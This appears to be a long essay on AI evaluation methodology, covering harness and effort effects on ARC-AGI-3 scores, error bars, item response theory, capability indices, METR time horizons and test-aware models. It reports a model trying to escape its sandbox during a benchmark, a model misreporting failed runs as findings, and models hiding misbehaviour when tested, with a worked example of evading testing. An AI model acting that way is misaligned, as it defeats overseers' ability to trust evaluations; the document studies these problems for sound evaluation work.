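Two laboratories can give the same items to the same model and get very different scores, because scores depend heavily on the test setup. A protocol therefore has to fix the exact version of the model, the harness, what the model remembers between steps, its tools, its reasoning effort, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and money. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers. Developers usually offer several levels, such as "low", "high" and "max".

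An AI company sells one model at several levels of reasoning effort, and customers put it in whatever harness they like, so testers have no single "as sold" condition to copy. A drug company, by contrast, settles the dose and dosage form before its large trials and then sells the drug that way. Reasoning effort is a bit like the dose, and the harness is a bit like the dosage form, since a drug can work as an injection and fail as a tablet.

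### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model's scores on the semi-private games in two harnesses, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
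| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two figures most people quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differed in both effort setting and harness. With the same effort setting, the adapter added 36 points at max effort, 45 at high and 81 at low.

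The harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had complained about the missing memory in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded all of the private reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. This is a severe handicap in a game whose rules the player has to discover by experiment. With both settings enabled, Sol's score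 on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Better memory also explains why the higher-scoring runs were more efficient. A model that retains its earlier conclusions needs less reasoning before each move. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both harnesses, and for those combinations the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

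Reasoning effort changed Astra's scores a lot in the standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but very little in the adapter, where they all fell within about three points. This is partly because scores near 100% have no room to spread out. Even so, one can't say how much reasoning effort helps Astra on this test without naming the harness.

Oddly, in the standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes its thinking in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. A tester could check this guess by comparing the notes from the two runs.

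### A comparison across two harnesses

The comparison that spread after the launch was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, without the adapter used for Astra, so the gap includes the adapter's effect as well as the difference between the models. TNW, which had printed the comparison in its launch coverage, later pointed out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

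In a well-known version of this mistake, a drug company tests its new drug at the best dose against an older drug at too low a dose. To separate the effects of the model and the harness, a tester needs four comparable scores, one for each model in each harness. Here only three are comparable, because OpenAI's adapted score for Sol comes from the public games and the others come from the semi-private ones.

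In the July episode, the two models also played different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games, which are harder. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised both of these scores in the same proportion, Sol would have reached about 22% on the semi-private games and stayed behind Opus 5.

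### Tools and repeated attempts

A harness can also give a model tools. The developer Jeremy Berman ran Opus 5 on the public games with a general coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of everything so far. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports a score of 96.2% for a total of $540. Berman had not told the model to write software, but it wrote 269 programs, including working simulators of nine of the games. The programs also serve as memory, since a model that has turned a rule into code doesn't have to work out the rule again.

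GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same set-up and needed about three times as many actions. In 7 of its 25 sessions, Sol tried to get out of the sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was using, to look for answers online. If it had succeeded, its score would have reflected how well it searches the web. A protocol has to specify whether the system may use the internet, and the tester has to enforce the rule and check the logs.

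In Berman's run, a second attempt raised the score for Opus 5 from 96.2% to 99.3%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, then used a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to rerun any game that scored below 80. They kept the higher of the two scores.

Rules like this can raise a score a lot without any change in ability. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of finishing a game on each attempt, independent of its other attempts. If the tester reruns the failures and keeps the better result, the agent finishes 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the games, with only 30% more runs. The rule also requires knowing which attempts went badly, which a benchmark shows but someone using the agent on a real problem may not know. Zeng and colleagues state their rule, so readers can allow for it.

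### The scores at the end of 2026

By December, newer models had raised the scores in both harnesses. These are the figures that Faisal (2026) gives in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, had put Fable 5.2 at 79%. The small discrepancy doesn't change the order.

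The ARC Prize contest, which announced its results on 4 December, tested systems under much tighter conditions. Entries had to run offline, so they couldn't call the big commercial models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard using a compressed open model, a single graphics processor and nine hours. Much of its design deals with memory. Each agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which survive when its working memory fills up. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices rather than any single one.

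These results don't give a single ranking. Fable 5.2 is ahead in the standard harness. Astra is ahead in the adapted column, but that column has no score for Fable 5.2. Astra's lead over Gemini in that column is only 2.5 points, at the top of the scale, while the same two models are 20.5 points apart in the standard harness. The contest winner scored slightly higher than Astra did in the standard harness, but its developers could spend months building software for this particular test.

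Changing only the effort level can also change rankings. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis at max effort, but one level down it ties with its rivals at 62.

### One harness for all, or the best for each

ARC Prize chose a plain harness with no tools because it makes comparisons fairer and shows a model's weaknesses more clearly. If every model runs in the same software, a better harness can't explain the gap between their scores. A fixed harness is also the best way to follow progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring. The top standard score then went from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and about 80% in November. If the foundation didn't change the harness over that period, better models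 must account for nearly all of the rise.

One objection to testing every model with the same software, or harness, is that it can hold some models back more than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on private reasoning that stays available. A model trained to write everything down would lose less when the harness discards that reasoning. The December figures are consistent with an uneven effect. The standard harness lowered Gemini 4 Argon's score by about 48 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by about 30, although Astra's loss may be understated because scores can't exceed 100%.

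The people in ARC Prize's own study could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, which also matters when comparing their scores with Sol's. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Depending on two settings, Sol scored either 13.3%, far below that average, or 38.3%, within ten points of it.

Those who prefer to test each model with its best harness want to measure the most the model can do. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score caused by forgetting could make a risky model look safe. But nobody knows when they have found the best harness, so the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and a company that can assign more engineers will get closer to its model's limit. The adapter also carries reasoning in a form that testers can't read, which makes it hard to check what the model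 is working from.

According to The Decoder, Chollet proposes ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings that every customer can use. He concedes that allowing such settings creates "a potential parity issue" between providers, but finds this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The boundary between fair and unfair help isn't always obvious. Berman's set-up, for example, contained no code written for ARC, but it gave the model a computer, which the standard harness doesn't provide.

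The adapted score is usually more relevant to someone deciding whether to buy or permit a model. In September, the adapted setup scored higher and cost less than the standard one, and any developer could switch on the same features, so customers had little reason to do without them. The standard score is better for comparing models or following progress, and it has the practical advantage of not yet being close to 100%.

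ARC Prize now promises to publish both, clearly labelled. This is sensible but won't prevent every bad comparison. Both Astra scores were already public on launch day, when the 99.9% and 7.8% began to circulate together. Including the test conditions in the system's name, as in "GPT-6 Astra, adapter, high effort", would help, because anyone who copies the score would be more likely to copy the conditions too.

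### Scores as a curve against cost

A single score also doesn't show how much it cost to achieve. On the cost chart in ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, a line connects one model's results at different levels of effort, and the lines for two models can cross. Suppose model A scores 40% for $100 and 60% for $1,000, while model B scores 50% and 55% for the same amounts. B is the better choice on the smaller budget and A on the larger one, so a table with one score for each model would lead readers with one of these budgets to choose the wrong model.

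With Astra in the adapter, each increase in effort lowered the cost, because the model finished games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. Only two of the six adapter settings, max and high, are worth considering. Max cost $17,332, while high cost $18,817 and scored 1.3 points higher. The other four cost more than max and scored lower. In the standard harness, max was the cheapest setting and scored highest.

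Spending limits can therefore determine the result. If the foundation had stopped every run at $20,000, no standard run would have finished, but four of the six adapter runs would have. According to its notes in July, the leaderboard showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All twelve Astra runs cost more than that.

Prices are also a poor measure of the work a model does. Mowshowitz reports that customers can run Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price, so the same answers can cost two different amounts. Counts of tokens and actions are more stable, and anyone can convert tokens to money at current prices.

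### What to record

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether customers can get it | Critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing scores for Llama 4 from an internal version, as TNW recalls. |
| Harness and its version, preferably with the code | The name "standard harness" doesn't guarantee that the software stayed the same. |
| What the model remembers after each step and once its memory is full | For GPT-6 Astra, the change of harness, mostly a change in memory, was worth between 36 and 81 points. |
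| Tools and internet access | A model that can write programs or look up answers is doing a different task. |
| Reasoning effort | OpenAI raised a published security-test score for Sol from 5.5% to 11.5% by using a level it doesn't sell, TNW reports. |
| Number of attempts, and the rule for choosing between them | Keeping the better of two results raises the score of an unchanged system. |
| Which set of items | Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the same harness. |
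| Limits on time, actions and spending, and which runs hit them | A run that the tester stopped early is weaker evidence of inability than one that got stuck. |
| Tokens, actions, time taken and cost | Prices change, and a faster service can cost more for the same work. |
| Every setting tried, including those left out of the headline | The best of six runs will tend to look better than a typical one. |

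## How many test items are needed, and how to compare scores from different tests

Even under fixed conditions, a score depends partly on luck. If ARC Prize had designed a different set of 135 games in the same style, or run the same model again, the result would have been somewhat different. Testers need to know how large this variation is before interpreting a difference between two models' scores. But only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported uncertainty or a statistical test.

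### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. The tester wants to know the model's average over the whole pool, and the score on the drawn items is an estimate of it. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in that estimate, is

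SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of items the model got right and n is the number of items. In about 95% of such tests, the true average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. With 135 items and a score of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/135) ≈ 0.039. The 95% interval is therefore about 7.7 points either way, from 62.3% to 77.7%.

ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit, and its scores therefore vary less than all-or-nothing marks, so the formula gives an upper limit on the margin of error. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the standard harness. If both played the 55 semi-private games, the 95% interval for that lead extends at most 16 points either way. The actual interval is probably much narrower, but calculating it requires the score on each game.

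The formula is also unreliable for extreme scores. A model that passes all 55 items gets a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail. For a perfect score, it is better to assume that the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of items. Here that is about 5%.

Few benchmark authors choose items at random, so the confidence interval accounts for chance differences in which items were drawn but not for bias in how they were selected. Someone who cares only about performance on these particular items can ignore the uncertainty from sampling items and count only the variation between runs.

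That variation can be large, because a model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. In an example from Miller, the model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two-thirds of the variance in the score then comes from the model's inconsistency and one-third from the choice of questions. On 135 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points with one attempt at each question and 3.0 with four. More attempts cannot bring it below 2.5, so reducing it further requires more questions.

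Miller advises against making every run give the same answer by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Doing so would turn a 60% chance of answering a question correctly into 100%, and a 40% chance into 0%. In his example, this removes the variation between runs but triples the variance due to the choice of questions.

Related test items give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which means the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. MGSM has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 unrelated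 ones. Repeated attempts are also related, so eight attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

### Errors by graders

Grading adds another kind of error. Suppose an AI grader fails 5% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. A model that answers 70% of items correctly scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5%, and one that answers 60% correctly scores 61%. Each score is within one point of the true value, but the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 8.5, so a tester would need nearly 40% more items to detect it.

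A tester who knows the two error rates can correct the observed score, q. The true rate is (q − f)/(1 − f − g), where f is the share of wrong answers passed and g is the share of right answers failed. People can estimate f and g by regrading a random sample of answers, though careful readers can disagree widely, as the physicists and AI graders did in the earlier study of Humanity's Last Exam.

The correction fails if the grader is more lenient with one model than with another. If it passes 15% of the weaker model's wrong answers because of their style, that model scores 63% instead of 61%. Adding items narrows the intervals but does not remove the two extra points, so the tester becomes more confident in a wrong figure.

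### How many items a comparison needs

The sample-size formula is the one from the migraine trial, with test items in place of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models near 70%, at the 5% significance level, a tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.21)/0.03² ≈ 3,660

items for each model, where 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3.

This assumes that each model gets its own set of items. If both models take the same items, much of the luck cancels out, because an easy draw helps both. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls from 0.42 to 0.42 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.21, and the number of items needed falls to about 1,830. The two models would disagree on roughly 385 of those, which provide all the evidence about which model is better. The better model would answer about 220 of them correctly and the other model 165.

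| Independent items | 95% interval around a 70% score | Smallest difference the test will usually detect, separate items | The same, shared items (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | ±7.7 points | 15.6 points | 11.0 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 1,830 | ±2.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 3,660 | ±1.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference between models. But the example assumes that the tester knows each model's exact chance of success on every question. If each model instead makes one pass-or-fail attempt per question, his formula gives about 3,880 questions. With ten attempts per question, it gives about 1,260. Repeated attempts are worthwhile when new questions are expensive to write and runs are cheap.

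The shared-item design is roughly equivalent to a crossover trial in medicine, where each patient takes both treatments at different times. Crossover trials work only for some medical conditions, because the first treatment may still be acting when the second begins. Testing one system on an item doesn't change the item for the next system, so testers can almost always use the paired design. They have to publish results for each item, or at least the correlation, because readers can't calculate the paired interval from two averages.

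### Item response theory

Pairing doesn't help if the two models took different tests. Schools have long had this problem with pupils who sit different versions of an exam, and the usual solution is item response theory. It estimates each test-taker's ability θ and each item's difficulty b at the same time, using the logistic curve σ(a(θ − b)) from the discussion of capability and propensity, where a is the slope.

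If two items each have a slope of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 2, a model with ability 1 gets the first right 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time. A model with ability 2 gets the first right 88% of the time and the second 50%.

In practice nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so a program searches for the values of both that best fit all the observed results. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so somebody has to choose the zero point. Somebody also has to choose the size of the unit.

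An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the items have equal slopes, five that the model gets right 95% of the time give about as much information as one that it gets right half the time. A test matched to the model's ability can therefore be much shorter.

Shared items make it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose two tests have 100 items each and share 20 of them. The shared items all have the same difficulty and a slope of 1. Model A takes the first test and gets 10 of the shared items and 50 of the other 80, for a total of 60. Model C takes the second and gets 15 of the shared items and 40 of the others, for a total of 55. Model A has the higher total, but C did better on the shared items. If the difficulty of the shared items is set to 0, A's ability is 0 and C's is 1.1, so the rest of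 the second test is harder than the rest of the first. Based on these estimates, C would have scored about 82 on A's test, and A about 30 on C's.

The whole conclusion depends on those 20 shared items. The 95% interval for the ability gap of 1.1 runs from about −0.2 to 2.4, so the two models might be equally able. Shared items are also the most likely to leak, since testers reuse them. If C's developer had trained it on them, C would look more able than it is, and its test would look harder than it is.

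### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI applies the same curve to whole benchmarks, using models tested on several benchmarks to link them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, fits the curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It uses 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations, and fills the gaps by assuming that a single number describes each model.

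The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, estimates a range of plausible values for each model and reports the average with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does:

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
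|---|---|---|
| Model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Model at 150 | 59% | 72% |

Leading models are often two index points apart. That gap should therefore mean a difference of about 10 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI when both models score near 50%, but only about 4 points on one like WeirdML.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves and that a 10-point jump should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do with IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as one from 85 to 100. This seems right, and it matters for claims about the pace of progress. Stretching one part of the scale would not change the models' ranking, but it could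 create or remove an apparent acceleration. The essay suggests that one such acceleration, in 2024, may be an artefact of measurement.

Summarising a model's ability in a single number is a bigger simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better on the images. In autumn 2026, differences like these changed which model ranked first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Astra's overall lead therefore depends on how many maths and software benchmarks are in the collection. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* publishes the separate scores so that readers can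 see this effect. Because it rescales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, they can't show whether maths has improved faster than software.

A model's score can also change without any change to the model, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results arrive. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, two points above Lee's figure. Developers may publish only their best results, which Epoch AI offsets with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It has no such remedy for developers who train towards particular benchmarks, and says the index may overrate some models for this reason.

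Even two scores calculated with the same method may not be comparable. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with those in the public index.

A deeper objection is that such an index may not measure ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, compares two methods of inferring abilities from benchmark scores. The first, from psychology, explains the scores by a few hidden abilities. But larger language models do better at almost everything, so the main "ability" this method finds is often little more than model size. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. The second method,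 from computer science, starts from the link between size and performance but treats every score as exact, so its estimates include noise from the particular benchmarks used.

Kearns combines the psychologists' and computer scientists' methods. In the combined method, a model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this method fitted the data better than the psychologists' method and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method.

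Epoch AI's index allows for measurement error but deliberately uses no information about model size or computation, so it could largely be tracking scale. This matters if the index is read as a measure of reasoning, but not if it is used to check whether this year's models beat last year's. Kearns's method can't easily determine how much scale explains the scores of the leading commercial models, because their developers mostly keep the sizes secret.

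### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, scores models on a scale of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less than the human's time.

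METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the curve from item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so the difficulty of a task doesn't depend on which models took the test.

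The formula also gives horizons for higher reliability. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1 but only about 70 minutes if β is 0.6. A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

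The choice of tasks greatly affects scores. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% (METR, 2026).

The problem is worst for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the test has no longer ones to show where it starts to fail. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

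In March, METR (2026) recalculated its results under other reasonable assumptions:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
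| Capping all tasks at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |

Nearly all of these alternatives lower the estimates for the best models, which suggests that the headline figures are somewhat too high, although most of the alternatives still fall within the published intervals. The 40% drop comes largely from a few tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on five public tasks, four of which are research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

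The shape of the standard curve can cause a model's 50% horizon to fall when its results improve. The curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so when a strong model fails one, the program fits a flatter curve overall. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours.

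Human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, METR uses researchers' guesses, and it estimates that 80% of these fall within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are probably rated that way partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the time horizons of the models that solve them.

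Many users would prefer a horizon at 99% reliability, since a tool that fails half the time needs constant supervision. METR (2026) estimates that measuring this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which is more than its entire current set. The rule for perfect records gives the same number, because 300 successes without a failure are just enough to put the failure rate below about 1%. Scoring errors would have to affect far fewer than 1% of the tasks, or they would obscure the real failures.

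Some objections would remain even with an unlimited supply of tasks. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, so a task that takes them eight hours may take much less time for an employee who knows the project. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can score, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Horizons also differ between fields and ways of working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put GPT-6 Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour when the model could not write out its reasoning. The range is wide because the model had nearly saturated that set of tasks as well.

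### Rating items by the abilities they demand

An index and a horizon both summarise a model's performance in one number. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues instead rate every item on 18 scales according to how much of each ability or kind of knowledge it demands. The letters problem from the AIME would rate high on logical and quantitative reasoning and low on knowledge of social science. The story of Ann's keys would need little mathematics but some ability to model other minds, which is the scale closest to strategic behaviour.

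A model's results then give it a level on each scale. If it solves most items that demand level 3 in logical reasoning but few that demand level 4, its ability lies between the two. Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to train a second program that predicts whether a system will succeed on a new item, including items from benchmarks the program wasn't trained on. The ratings don't depend on which other systems took the test, whereas item response theory estimates difficulty from the results of a particular group of models.

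This is the most promising of the three methods for explaining why a model fails. If two benchmarks are both presented as tests of reasoning but one mostly requires specialist knowledge, the ratings would show the difference. The ratings can also be used to choose a small, representative set of items, as *Scales++* (2025) does with 16 of the scales.

Much depends on the ratings, though, which come from an AI model. *Scales++* used GPT-4o to rate each item from 0 to 5 with a written guide. GPT-4o is far weaker than today's best models and may misjudge what a problem demands if it can't solve it. In the earlier battery of propensity items, one model's ratings exactly matched another's intended levels less than a third of the time, which is a reason to have people check a sample here as well. Hard items also tend to be hard in several ways at once, in which case the results can't show which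 ability was missing. A rating describes only the item, so it can't account for a system that has memorised the answer.

### Whether a common scale predicts useful work

An index that summarises benchmarks well could still be a poor guide to what a model can do for its users. Surrogate endpoints in medicine raise the same concern, and doctors trust one only after trials have shown that changes in it go with changes in patients' health. The corresponding check for AI is to compare index scores with results on work that was not used to calculate the index.

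Over long periods, the index predicts METR's time horizons well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a line relating capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The capability score explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), whereas the median for individual benchmarks was 62%. But METR's tasks themselves resemble benchmarks, and the models span several years of rapid progress, over which almost any two measures of ability would rise together.

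Separating models that are close to each other is a harder test of the index. Epoch AI has tried this on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models did tasks such as designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders applied the same standards they use for employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which is consistent with their similar index scores.

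A score of 65% was still a failure on every task, because someone would have had to find and fix the mistakes. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models. An ordinary benchmark with a stored answer might never expose this kind of error.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the index. If Epoch AI's work were treated as another benchmark, that 17-point gap would correspond to about 4 index points on a slope like ARC-AGI's and about 11 on one like WeirdML's. The second figure is more than half the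 distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Some of the 17-point gap may be luck. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. If the November round was about as large, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval would be about plus or minus 17 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from almost zero to more than 30 points. The tasks also come from a single employer, whose work is mostly research and writing.

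Another employer might well prefer the other model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. The earlier Astra's software scores fit this finding, which suggests that part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the kind of work tested, not from chance.

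The index is therefore reasonably good for comparing generations of models but poor for choosing between the leading ones. A company choosing between two leading models could try both on 30 of its own tasks and have someone grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If the spread is the same as in the example above, the company could measure the gap between the models to within about 9 points.

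## Testing a system that may recognise the test

Evaluators can hide a model's name from the people who grade its work, and this blinding works as well for AI as it does in drug trials. Keeping the model from recognising that it is being tested is much harder. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, passing is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

### What blinding hides

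Patients in a blinded drug trial still know that they are in a trial. This may change how they feel or behave, but about equally in both groups, so most of the effect disappears when researchers compare the groups. A pass-or-fail test of an AI model usually has no second group, so if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, the tester cannot remove that effect from the result. The tester therefore has to hide from the model that it is being tested, or compare conditions in which awareness of the test affects its behaviour equally.

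Kovařík and colleagues, who reproduced the case of Claude 3.7 planning wrong answers, recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars passed official tests by switching to a low-emission mode. The cars had no intentions, and the same problem can arise in an AI system without any. Training only has to make the system behave differently in tests than in use.

When a model recognises a test, the results are distorted most if the test measures propensity, meaning what the model tends to do. A model that turns down a chance to sabotage a task may have done so because it expected to be observed. Solving a hard problem by legitimate means still shows that a model can solve it, even if it knew it was being tested.

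### The odds after 1,000 clean tests

In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it writes secure code in every test. Before testing, the company thinks the model is equally likely to be good or bad. A good model always tries to write secure code, while a bad one would rather plant security flaws once it is in use.

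Suppose a bad model fails at random on a fixed 1% of tasks. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the model was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, passing every test lowers the odds that it is bad to about 1 in 23,000. That is strong evidence, although a bad model that passed would go on to cause about 100 failures.

Now suppose that the bad model chooses its failure rate p, but can't tell tests from real use. It gains one point for each failure in use and nothing for good behaviour, and it also gets nothing if the company doesn't release it. Its expected gain is

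(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

which is the chance of passing times the number of failures afterwards. A higher p raises the second part and lowers the first, and the product is largest at p = 1/1,001. The model then passes about 37% of the time and goes on to cause about 10 failures. For the tester, a pass lowers the probability that the model is bad from 50% to 0.37/1.37, or 27%.

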